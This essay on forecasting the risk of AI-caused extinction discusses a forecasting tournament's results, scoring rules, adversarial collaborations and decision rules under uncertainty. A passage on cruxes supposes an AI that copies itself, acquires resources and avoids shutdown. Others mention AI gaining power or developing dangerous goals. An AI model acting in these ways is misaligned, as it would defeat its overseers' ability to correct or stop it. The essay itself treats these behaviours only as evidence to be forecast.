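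Their main example shows why this might produce honest work. Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three answers match. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Once all three have chosen the same answer, nobody gains by switching alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the game always does the serious modelling, their best choice is to do it too, provided that everyone expects it to lead to the same answer.

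An experiment with about 1,500 members of the public supports the method. A third of them received no reward for accuracy, a third earned money for being accurate, and a third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first. However, the researchers could soon check the answers to these questions, and careful people can often agree on questions of that kind. In the tournament, superforecasters and specialists worked for months, and their median estimates of the risk of extinction through AI still differed by a factor of eight. The assumption that serious work leads everyone to the same answer therefore fails for the kind of question that most needs the method.

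The published medians are also based on participants' own estimates of each long-run risk, which carried no reward for accuracy. Participants were rewarded for accuracy when they then predicted the answers of the superforecasters and the specialists.

People with better reciprocal scores tended to give lower risks. Among the top fifth by score, the median estimate for extinction through AI by 2100 was 0.088% for 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for 5 specialists. However, a high score may partly reflect familiarity with other superforecasters rather than better judgment. Hadshar points out that superforecasters outscored specialists only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a fairly small social group and often discuss forecasts together. The two groups were about equally good at predicting specialists.

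The method may work less well in future tournaments. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the medians from this tournament are now public, so participants could submit forecasts close to them. The forecasts would then converge even if nobody had learned anything about the risk.

### The first results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Four of the questions were about progress in AI. Three concerned scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

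| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the specialists. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models. If we count them as one surprise, the specialists gave it two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, which would give a factor of about 65.

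Superforecasters were more accurate than specialists on the climate questions. Climate specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both AI and climate, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The AI specialists may have done better partly because specialists expect their own field to advance quickly, and AI happened to do so.

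Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public who answered the same questions. But the typical participant did no better than a formula that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple formulas do well on both.

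The institute also found no link between participants' accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risk. The most accurate quarter was not consistently more or less worried than the least accurate quarter.

Karger predicted in 2024 that participants' accuracy on short-run questions would not be linked to how worried they were about AI. He had found that the most worried third and the least worried third made nearly the same short-run forecasts, so the answers to those questions could not have shown which third was right. Because the questions separated the two views poorly, the lack of a link doesn't show that the views are equally good.

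### Why a track record says little about rare events

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of extinction at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a long record of past forecasts would not show which of them to believe, because scoring rules hardly penalise people who overestimate very small risks.

They imagine two forecasters who answer many questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The exact forecaster always gives the true probability. The cautious forecaster does the same but never goes below 1%. They ask how many questions each would have to answer for the exact forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

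The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the cautious forecaster says ε, here 0.01, the expected score is worse by (ε − p)². This happens only when p is below ε, so the average disadvantage over all questions is

Δ = ∫₀^ε (ε − p)² dp = ε³ / 3 ≈ 0.0000003.

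The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For small p, the cautious forecaster's expected disadvantage on one question is about p ln(p/ε) + ε − p, so the average is

Δ = ∫₀^ε [p ln(p/ε) + ε − p] dp = ε² / 4 = 0.000025.

Luck affects the scores far more than this. The variance σ² of a single score is about 0.04 under the Brier rule and 0.25 under the logarithmic rule. If each forecaster answers a separate set of N questions, the difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of √(2σ²/N). For a 95% chance that the exact forecaster comes out ahead, Δ must be about 1.64 times as large as that, so

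N = 2 × 1.64² × σ² / Δ².

This gives about 2 billion questions under the logarithmic rule and 2 trillion under the Brier rule, more than anyone will ever answer. Narayanan and Kapoor give 100 million and a trillion, respectively, because they kept only the powers of ε (1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶).

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two forecasters answer different questions, but people in a tournament usually answer many of the same ones. If both answer all the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, because their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. The number of questions needed then falls to about 110,000 under the logarithmic rule and 80,000 under the Brier rule.

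A tester could do better still by asking only about very unlikely events. Suppose the cautious forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events that really have a probability of one in a million. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If the 1% forecasts were right, the chance of that would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 5%.

So 300 well-chosen questions could be enough to detect the error that Narayanan and Kapoor call "simply empirically undetectable". Distinguishing a probability of one in a million from one in a billion in the same way would take about 3 million questions.

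Their conclusion still holds for AI, but for a different reason. A tester would need a list of hundreds of separate dangers similar enough to extinction through AI that skill at forecasting them would carry over, and nobody has such a list. This is again the problem of choosing a reference class, which a better scoring rule would not solve.

Karger suggests testing people on small probabilities that researchers already know. He asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the true figure at around 1 in 50,000. Such tests could show which ways of asking help people to handle small numbers, but they would not show whether someone understands AI. Giving members of the public examples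 of this kind had enormously reduced their estimates, but by the time of the interview nobody had tried it with the superforecasters or the specialists.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that scoring rules push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens. A forecaster who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million gets the best expected score by saying 0.5%. That is close to the top of the range, but it is also the fair price for a bet, for the same reason as in the earlier two-urn example. The rule does not distort the forecast here, but a reader who sees only 0.5% will not know that the forecaster thought the risk might be negligible.

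Some forecasters reply that these numbers are still useful because they show what would change people's minds. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. The first sees a 1% chance that attackers will use AI to shut down the American power grid for a day, and would raise their extinction estimate a hundredfold, to 1 in 10,000, if it happened. (Anything higher would be inconsistent with their current estimate, because 1% of it would exceed one in a million.) The second gives the attack an 80% chance and would move only from 10% to 10.2%. A policymaker can learn from these answers what each person expects, and that the attack would surprise only the first.

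This is a good argument for publishing forecasts with the reasons for them. It doesn't show that either figure is right, and it works best if people can name events that would soon bring their estimates closer together.

### Searching for cruxes

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such events in a smaller project. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. A version of the paper appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

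The organisers chose 22 people because they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two specialists. The other 11, the concerned participants, were specialists recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

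At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.1% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute found moderate evidence that misunderstanding did not cause the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a reader who commented on its account noted that the concerned group began its own summary with the point that survival requires many things to go right, and the sceptics left this out when summarising the concerned group's view. The omission is serious because listing the steps in a different order can change an estimate a great deal, as Carlsmith's reviewers showed. Still, Karger saw no sign that another thousand hours of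 discussion would have produced agreement.

The participants then looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance and would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The table combines those figures with invented ones for a concerned person, who gives the finding a 50% chance.

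| Result by 2030 | Sceptic's estimate | Concerned person's estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.1% | 20% | 19.9 points |
| Evaluators find these abilities | 1% | 30% | 29 points |
| Evaluators do not find them | 0.09% | 10% | 9.9 points |

Neither person can expect their own estimate to rise or fall on average, because today's estimate is already the average of the two possible later ones, weighted by how likely that person thinks each result is. But they disagree about which result is likely. If the evaluators find nothing, as the sceptic expects, the concerned person's estimate falls and the gap halves. If they find these abilities, both estimates rise and the gap in percentage points grows, but the ratio of the concerned person's estimate to the sceptic's falls from 200 to 30.

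The real cruxes had much smaller effects than this example. For the median pair of participants, one of the best cruxes was expected to close 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between them, or about 5% of the gap. The institute could not say whether that is unusually low, because nobody had measured AI questions this way before. If a single question could settle a disagreement, people would probably have noticed it already. Several cruxes together might close more of the gap, but the study did not measure how participants would respond to combinations.

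The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions tended to be about whether researchers could align AI systems with human intentions, while the sceptics looked for evidence of lethal technologies or harmful attempts by AI to gain power. A major war between great powers would have changed the concerned group's estimates considerably, perhaps because it would speed up military investment in AI. Popular topics, such as AI's effect on the economy in the next few years and most measures of its abilities, were weak cruxes. That fits the tournament's results, in which accuracy about test scores was unrelated to views on extinction.

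### Closer agreement over a thousand years

The groups' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, very low wellbeing and major falls in population. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

Both groups also agreed that AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics put the probability at 90% and the concerned group at 88%. But the sceptics' median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. Some sceptics thought AI would need strong physical abilities as well as cognitive ones to do severe harm, and that a long list of tasks would still require people.

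Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, as the tournament's medians also suggest. The ratio between the groups' median estimates of the risk of extinction through AI fell from 200 to 8 when the date changed from 2030 to 2100 and the outcome stayed the same.

The longer period would not explain the whole difference if the risk were spread evenly. About 2.3 percentage points of the sceptics' 30% over a thousand years would then fall before 2100, nearly twenty times their estimate of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by that date. The sceptics must therefore expect most of the harm after 2100, or be counting outcomes that are terrible but fall short of an existential catastrophe. The organisers changed the period and the list of outcomes together, so the answers do not show how much each mattered.

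The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements concern what happens once powerful AI exists, so agreeing on when it will arrive would not settle them.

### Better questions

If popular questions about AI are poor cruxes, researchers may be able to find better ones. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters. They asked each person to name reasonably likely events that would greatly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions.

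Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and what their risk estimate would be if it did or did not happen. From these, the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects to change their mind after learning the answer, as a percentage of the maximum possible. A question has little value by this measure if the forecaster thinks the event will almost certainly not happen, even if it would change their estimate enormously.

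Thirteen of the new questions were compared with the 10 most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions with answers by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The table shows some of the scores.

| Question | Share of the maximum value |
|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths by 2050, with an ineffective response? | 6.34% |
| Does AI take away basic freedoms or access to money from many people in a country by 2030? | 3.55% |
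| Does research on aligning very advanced AI succeed? (popular question) | 0.28% |
| Does AI match human intelligence? (popular question) | 0.14% |

The last row concerns human-machine parity, the subject of the 96% Metaculus forecast discussed earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that question was of little use for judging the danger, and these superforecasters' answers support that view.

However, nine times a very small number is still small, and even the best question in the table offers only about 6% of the information that these forecasters could possibly get. That question asks whether AI has already killed many people, and evidence that it has would arrive only after some of the harm that the forecasts were meant to help prevent. There were also only eight forecasters, and they had to answer many difficult questions quickly. The specialists preferred questions about alignment and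 advanced abilities. But they were all very worried about the risk, while the superforecasters were all fairly sceptical, so the study can't show whether those preferences came from their training or from their views on the risk.

### What the gap says about priors

Bayes' rule has a second form that helps to explain why the debates changed so little. If we convert a probability p to odds of p / (1 − p), then

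new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Two people who agree on that ratio both multiply their odds by it, so one person's odds remain the same multiple of the other's. The two analysts of car claims began with priors of 50% and 10%, which are odds nine times apart. After a hundred vehicle years with nine claims, their probabilities were 98% and 87%, but their odds were still nine times apart. They appeared to agree only because both probabilities were now close to 100%.

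Small probabilities are almost the same as their odds, so a difference in priors remains visible. A sceptic might put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.12% and a concerned person at 20%. To bring the sceptic up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. To bring the sceptic up to 90%, that ratio would have to be about 7,500. The METR crux would have increased the sceptics' odds about tenfold.

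If two groups start from different priors and the shared evidence is weak, we should therefore expect a gap between their estimates to remain after months of honest discussion. The gap need not mean that either group was stubborn, though the journal article gives some reason to suspect that people also defended their existing views.

The groups' explanations suggest where their priors came from. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans, a more intelligent species, reached new continents. Both of these reference classes contain real cases, but no record shows which one a future AI belongs to, so collecting more examples of either would not settle the argument.

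General beliefs about how fragile the world is may also matter. In the tournament, people who gave high risks for AI also tended to give high risks for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Karger thinks this could reflect optimism or pessimism about humanity, or a reasonable belief that the dangers are connected, for example because AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The tournament's data cannot separate these explanations.

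The groups differed about likelihoods as well as priors. The concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future and wanted demonstrations. A new argument could therefore change one group's estimates without changing the other's.

The tournament's estimates of extinction through AI are assumption-driven by the definition used so far. Replacing one group's judgment with the other's changes the figure by a factor of eight, and the first 38 answers gave no reason to prefer either group. The factor of more than a hundred in the adversarial collaboration is a worse guide to ordinary disagreement, because the organisers chose people with opposing views. The true risk could lie outside both ranges, and Karger warns against assuming that it lies between the two groups' estimates, since both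 could be too high or too low.

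## Stating the estimate and acting on it

The tournament produced two median estimates of the risk of extinction through AI by 2100, 0.38% and 3%, and no good reason to prefer either. Governments and companies still have to decide which safety measures to pay for. The decisions they can make depend partly on how forecasters state the estimate, because a single number, a range and a ranking each suit a different decision rule.

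### A single number and expected value

Someone who follows the expected value rule weights each possible loss by its probability and buys a safety measure whenever the expected loss it prevents exceeds its cost. Suppose a measure costs $10 billion and would halve the risk of a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The measure is worth buying if the risk is 1%, because it prevents $50 billion of expected loss, but not if the risk is 0.1%, because it then prevents only $5 billion.

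The choice of average can reverse the decision. If an official thinks that 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally likely to be right, the mean is 0.37% and the median is 0.1%. The measure is worth buying at 0.37% but not at 0.1%. Calculating expected value requires the mean, so an official who multiplies the loss by a survey's median may get the wrong answer. Reporting only a single number also hides how far apart the three estimates were.

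The rule becomes hard to use when the possible loss is vast. Suppose the same $10 billion would halve the risk of human extinction, and an analyst values each of 8 billion lives at $10 million. The measure is then worth buying at any risk above 1 in 4 million. If the analyst also counts 10 quadrillion people who might live in the future, the threshold falls to 1 in 5 trillion.

Nobody can distinguish a risk of 1 in 5 trillion from one a thousand times smaller, so the decision depends on how many future people the analyst counts. A critic can use the same arithmetic to reject the measure by suggesting that it has a 1 in a trillion chance of causing extinction.

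One remedy is to ignore all risks below some limit, such as 1 in a million, but an analyst can then get a larger risk ignored by dividing it up. For example, the analyst could split a risk of 1 in 10,000 into a thousand routes with a risk of 1 in 10 million each, all below the limit.

The tournament's medians are far too large to raise this problem. It affects people who think the risk is perhaps one in a billion but want to spend heavily because the loss would be so great.

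### The break-even probability

Often an official doesn't need to know the risk, only whether it is above the point at which a measure pays for itself. This break-even probability is

p = cost / (loss × share of risk removed).

The break-even probability for the $10 billion measure is 10 / (10,000 × 0.5), or 0.2%. For a second measure, which would halve a different risk of the same size but costs $0.1 billion, it is 0.002%. The table shows the expected loss that each measure prevents, minus its cost.

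| Estimate of the risk | $10 billion measure | $0.1 billion measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −$9.5 billion | +$0.4 billion |
| 0.1% | −$5 billion | +$4.9 billion |
| 1% | +$40 billion | +$49.9 billion |

People whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred can all support the cheaper measure, but they would have to at least narrow their disagreement before they could agree on the expensive one.

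The other inputs to the formula may also be guesses. If the cheaper measure removes only 5% of the risk instead of 50%, its break-even probability rises to 0.02%, and someone who puts the risk at 0.01% should no longer support it. An analyst should vary the cost, the loss and the share of risk removed before reporting that everyone agrees.

### A range of probabilities

If an estimate ranges from 0.01% to 1%, a cautious rule is to act only when acting is worthwhile at every probability in the range. This rule supports the $0.1 billion measure but doesn't settle whether to take the $10 billion one.

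When the rule gives no answer, the law usually stays as it is, because there is no reason under the rule to introduce the $10 billion measure or to repeal it if it is already required. The rule also gives a veto to whoever holds the most extreme estimate, so the outcome can depend heavily on which estimates count as defensible.

Another rule is to assume the worst probability in the range and choose the option with the smallest expected loss. If that probability is 1%, doing nothing has an expected cost of $100 billion. Buying the $10 billion measure has an expected cost of $60 billion, including the remaining risk, so under this rule it is the better choice.

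This rule always gives an answer, but the answer depends on the most pessimistic estimate. If one more expert estimated 10%, the same rule would justify spending up to $500 billion. The rule can also favor doing nothing once the measure's own possible harms are included. Suppose the measure could slow medical research, at an expected cost of anywhere from nothing to $50 billion. The worst case with the measure is then $110 billion, and doing nothing looks safer.

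A compromise is to give some weight to each end of the range. With the original figures, the $10 billion measure is worth buying if the 1% estimate gets more than about 19% of the weight. But putting 19% of the weight on 1% and 81% on 0.01% gives an average of about 0.2%, the break-even probability, so choosing the weights here amounts to choosing a single probability.

### Conditional forecasts and contingency plans

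LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. A government that doesn't know which scenario is coming can still use forecasts like these by planning for each one and deciding in advance which observation would make it switch plans.

Coastal planners already work this way. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, recommend taking short-term actions that leave later options open, monitoring warning signals, and setting trigger points for decisions. Flood defences can last more than fifty years, but estimates of sea-level rise beyond 2050 vary widely. Because the defences also take a long time to build, the trigger point has to come well before they are needed.

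The same is true of AI, where the delay may matter even more. If a safety law took 18 months to come into force and the length of tasks AI systems can do doubled every four months, that length would grow about 23-fold between the trigger and the law taking effect. A government that waited until systems reached a dangerous level would be far too late. LEAP's panel will not vote on which scenario occurred until the end of 2030, so its verdict couldn't serve as a trigger either.

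To decide how much to spend on preparing for a scenario that may never happen, an official needs at least a rough probability for it, which conditional forecasts don't provide. If preparation costs $1 billion now and would save $20 billion under rapid progress, it is worth paying for when the chance of rapid progress is above 5%. The panel's estimate is about 20%, so preparation would still be worth paying for if that estimate were three times too high.

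### Bands and risk matrices

Forecasters who can't defend an exact number may still be able to defend an order of magnitude. They can then use a risk matrix, a grid that combines a band for likelihood with a band for severity. Touzet and colleagues cite Britain's National Risk Register, which uses a matrix to compare dangers as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a matrix that rates the risks of AI systems by likelihood and severity. Most of the likelihood bands span a factor of ten. The six severity bands run from at least one death to at least 500 million, with equivalents for economic damage and other harms. Each combination has a risk level from 0 to 9, and a company could, for example, refuse to release a system above a certain level. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that broad bands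 avoid false precision and make unprecedented events easier to assess.

The tournament's median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was 0.01% among superforecasters and 0.35% among AI specialists. A catastrophe as the tournament defined it falls in the highest severity band, so both medians give a risk level of 8, even though they differ by a factor of 35. (A figure just below 0.01% would give a 7.) If level 8 requires action, the two groups don't need to settle their disagreement before acting.

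The matrix is much less useful for deciding how much to spend. The break-even probability of 0.2% falls inside the band from 0.1% to 1%, so knowing that the risk is in that band would not show whether the $10 billion measure is worth buying.

Risk levels can also rank dangers differently than expected losses do. A 1 in a million chance of losing $400 trillion has a risk level of 7 and an expected loss of $0.4 billion. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $35 trillion has a level of only 6, though its expected loss is $3.5 billion. Giving extra weight to the worst disasters may be reasonable, since nobody can recover from some of them, but it is a value judgment that readers may not notice in a table of scores.

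Simpler matrices can be much worse. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes one in which the user multiplies a likelihood score by a severity score, each from 1 to 5. In its example, any chance below 1% scores 1 for likelihood, and a single death scores 5 for severity. A 0.5% chance of human extinction therefore gets the same overall score as a 0.5% chance of one death.

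When assessors still disagree after discussion, Wisakanto and colleagues use the highest estimate, which guards against the worst case in the range. They also report the highest level among the scenarios instead of adding the scenarios together. This can understate the total risk. Ten separate routes to a global catastrophe, each with a probability of 0.005%, would be reported as level 7, although their combined probability of 0.05% would be at level 8.

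### Rankings and priorities

A funder with a fixed budget may only need to rank its options. Suppose the funder has $1 billion, and three measures would each remove a separate part of the same risk.

| Measure | Cost | Share of risk removed | Share removed per $0.1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.2 billion | 10% | 5% |
| B | $0.5 billion | 15% | 3% |
| C | $1 billion | 20% | 2% |

Buying A and B removes 25% of the risk for $0.7 billion, which is better than spending the whole budget on C, whether the risk is 10% or one in a million. Murray and colleagues similarly suggest looking for bottlenecks. If one AI capability opens up a set of routes to harm, safety work can concentrate on that capability.

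The ranking doesn't justify the budget, though. If the risk is one in a million and the loss is $10 trillion, A and B together prevent only $2.5 million of expected loss.

### Testing a policy against many sets of assumptions

The methods so far mostly start with an estimate and then choose a policy. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) describes robust decision making, which reverses that order. It recommends this method for deep uncertainty, where people don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities of its inputs or the values by which to judge the results.

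An analyst uses a computer to test a proposed policy under many plausible combinations of assumptions. The analyst then looks for combinations under which the policy does badly, changes the policy to protect against them, and tests it again. A robust policy does well compared with the alternatives under most of the combinations, even if it is rarely the best.

A small example with the $10 billion measure shows the steps. The table gives each policy's total expected cost, in billions of dollars. Regret is a policy's extra cost compared with the best policy in the same column.

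| Policy | Risk is 0.01% | Risk is 0.1% | Risk is 1% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| Buy the measure now | 10.5 | 15 | 60 | 9.5 |
| Monitor, and buy it after a warning | 1.5 | 10.5 | 60.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, but the warning comes too late | 1.5 | 10.5 | 100.5 | 40.5 |
| Monitor and prepare, and buy it after a warning | 3.5 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 2.5 |

Monitoring costs $0.5 billion and is supposed to produce a warning only if the risk is 1%. It looks like an excellent policy only if the measure doesn't take years to set up. The revised policy in the last row adds $2 billion for preparation, so that the measure can start as soon as a warning comes.

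The revised policy still fails if no warning ever comes. The analyst can calculate how likely that would have to be for buying the measure now to be better, without estimating how likely it actually is. Suppose the official thinks the risk is either 1% or 0.01%. If both are equally likely, buying now is better once the chance of getting no warning is above 11%. If the 1% figure has only a 20% chance of being right, that threshold rises to 64%. If it has a 10% chance, the revised policy is better whatever the chance of getting no warning.

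Lempert and colleagues present a real case in a similar way. In a study of strategies for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, the best choice depended mainly on the probabilities of drastic climate damage and of a highly variable climate. A chart showed how high each probability would have to be to justify abandoning the proposed strategy. Experts could leave most of the other uncertainties unresolved.

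Robust decision making still requires judgment. The analyst chooses the models, the range for each input and the list of policies, and a policy can look robust because nobody tested the assumption that would make it fail. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge this and advise reviewers to ask which plausible models, values and alternatives the analyst left out. They also accept that starting with probabilities is probably better when science clearly limits what could happen, or when there are few ways to hedge.

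### When it pays to wait for a measurement

Information has value for a decision only if it could change what someone does. Its value is the expected loss from the best choice without it, minus the expected loss when the choice can depend on that information.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is 1% and an 80% chance that it is 0.01%. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $20.8 billion, and buying the $10 billion measure has an expected total cost of $20.4 billion, so the official should narrowly prefer to buy. A perfect study would let the official buy only if the risk is 1%. The expected cost would then be

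0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 1 = $12.8 billion,

which makes the study worth up to $7.6 billion. A study that gives the right answer 80% of the time would be worth about $4.5 billion.

The disaster could happen while the official waits for a study's result. If the danger is spread evenly over ten years and the less reliable study takes one year, the delay reduces that study's value to about $3.7 billion. If more than about 55% of the danger falls within the waiting period, the official should buy the measure at once, even if the study is free.

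The study is worth nothing for the $0.1 billion measure because the official should buy the measure whatever the study finds. If someone considering the $10 billion measure puts the risk at 0.5%, and the study could only move that estimate to 0.4% or 0.6%, it would also be worth nothing to them, because both figures are above the break-even probability.

Assumption-driven estimates often have this problem because, by definition, the available data would not move them much. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, one of the best questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. Waiting for the answer to such a question makes sense mainly when someone's estimate is close to the break-even probability. Otherwise, researchers need a new kind of measurement that both sides would accept as relevant.

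Murray and colleagues say that risk models can show which sources of uncertainty are largest and where more tests would help most. The largest uncertainty may not be the most useful one to test, because an input can be uncertain by a factor of a hundred without affecting the decision, while a much smaller uncertainty about another input could reverse it.

### Stating confidence separately

A probability doesn't show how good the evidence for it is, so the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, rates probability and confidence on separate scales. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains how the two scales work.

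The likelihood scale assigns each term a range of probabilities. "Likely" means 66 to 100%, "very unlikely" 0 to 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0 to 1%. The confidence scale has five steps, from "very low" to "very high". It reflects the quality and consistency of the evidence and how far experts agree, and readers should not treat it as a probability. Authors should not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

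The guidance also matches the precision of a statement to the state of the evidence.

| What the evidence supports | What the authors should report |
|---|---|
| The process is poorly known or hard to measure | The evidence and the level of agreement, but no confidence level |
| The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence, if possible |
| An order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible, including confidence in any assumptions that matter a lot |
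| A range | A probability for the range, if possible |
| The probability of an event | That probability, if confidence in it is high |
| A full distribution | The distribution, if confidence in it is high |

Extinction caused by AI probably belongs in the first row, because nobody has observed the process and experts disagree about how it would work. Authors who followed this guidance strictly would describe the evidence and the disagreement but would not publish either of the tournament's medians as the probability.

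The likelihood scale also works poorly for rare disasters. Estimates of 0.01% and 1% both count as "exceptionally unlikely", but the $10 billion measure is worth buying only at 1%. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to give an exact range instead of a word when they have enough information, and to report on unlikely outcomes that would have serious effects.

One confidence level can combine several things. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who have studied how intelligence analysts express uncertainty, distinguish the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and how much new information might change the estimate. Separating these is useful because they call for different actions. A wide range of reasonable opinion is a reason to look for a policy that works across the range. If new information could soon change the estimate a lot, that is a reason to consider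 waiting.

The engineer Elisabeth Paté-Cornell addressed a related problem in 1996, which was how much analysis a decision needs. She described six levels:

- Level 0 identifies the hazard without measuring it.
- Level 1 describes the worst case.
- Level 2 gives a plausible upper bound.
- Level 3 gives a best estimate.
- Level 4 gives a probability distribution for the size of the loss.
- Level 5 gives several such distributions, to show how far experts or models disagree.

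A lower level is sometimes enough. If a hazard costs almost nothing to remove, identifying it may be all that is needed. If a measure's break-even probability is 0.2% and a sound upper bound on the risk is 0.05%, nobody needs a best estimate to reject it. But the $10 billion measure needs level 5 or something close to it, because a single distribution would hide the disagreement that the decision depends on.

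### Giving no probability at all

In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the twenty-first century, produced with six computer models. The team argued that nobody could say how likely any of them was. In May 2001 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in the journal *Nature* that people need to know how likely dangerous warming is before they can decide how to respond (Schneider, 2001, *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*). Two members of the scenario team replied in July that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001, *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*).

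van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions*, set out the arguments on both sides. Schneider's side thought that users would need probabilities anyway, and that experts could estimate them better than users could. The scenario team answered that emissions depend on social choices, which differ from natural systems, and that inventing probabilities would hide ignorance behind expert opinion. Schneider replied that scientists often have to estimate probabilities for natural systems they can't measure either.

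Events soon supported Schneider's prediction about users. Later in 2001, two climate scientists gave equal weight to every scenario they used to estimate a probability range for future warming. The probabilities that equal weights produce depend on how the team divided up the possible futures. The scenarios belonged to four main storylines, and one of these, a world of fast growth and open markets, had three versions. That world gets a 25% chance if the four storylines are weighted equally, but 50% if each of its three versions counts separately.

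The scenario team was right that a probability for the whole century's emissions would have depended heavily on judgments about politics and technology. But by refusing to give one, the team left those judgments to other people, who often knew less about the scenarios.

People who avoid numbers may also fall back on vague words. Philip Tetlock said at a conference in June 2026 that a phrase such as "a distinct possibility" can mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

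van Vuuren and colleagues tried a middle course. They accepted that nobody could give the storylines probabilities, but they did give probabilities to inputs such as economic growth within each one. After 750 runs of an energy model, they estimated total emissions over the century at 800 to 2,500 billion tonnes of carbon without climate policy. This shows how much of the range comes from the choice of storyline and how much from uncertainty within each. It doesn't help someone who has to know which storyline to expect.

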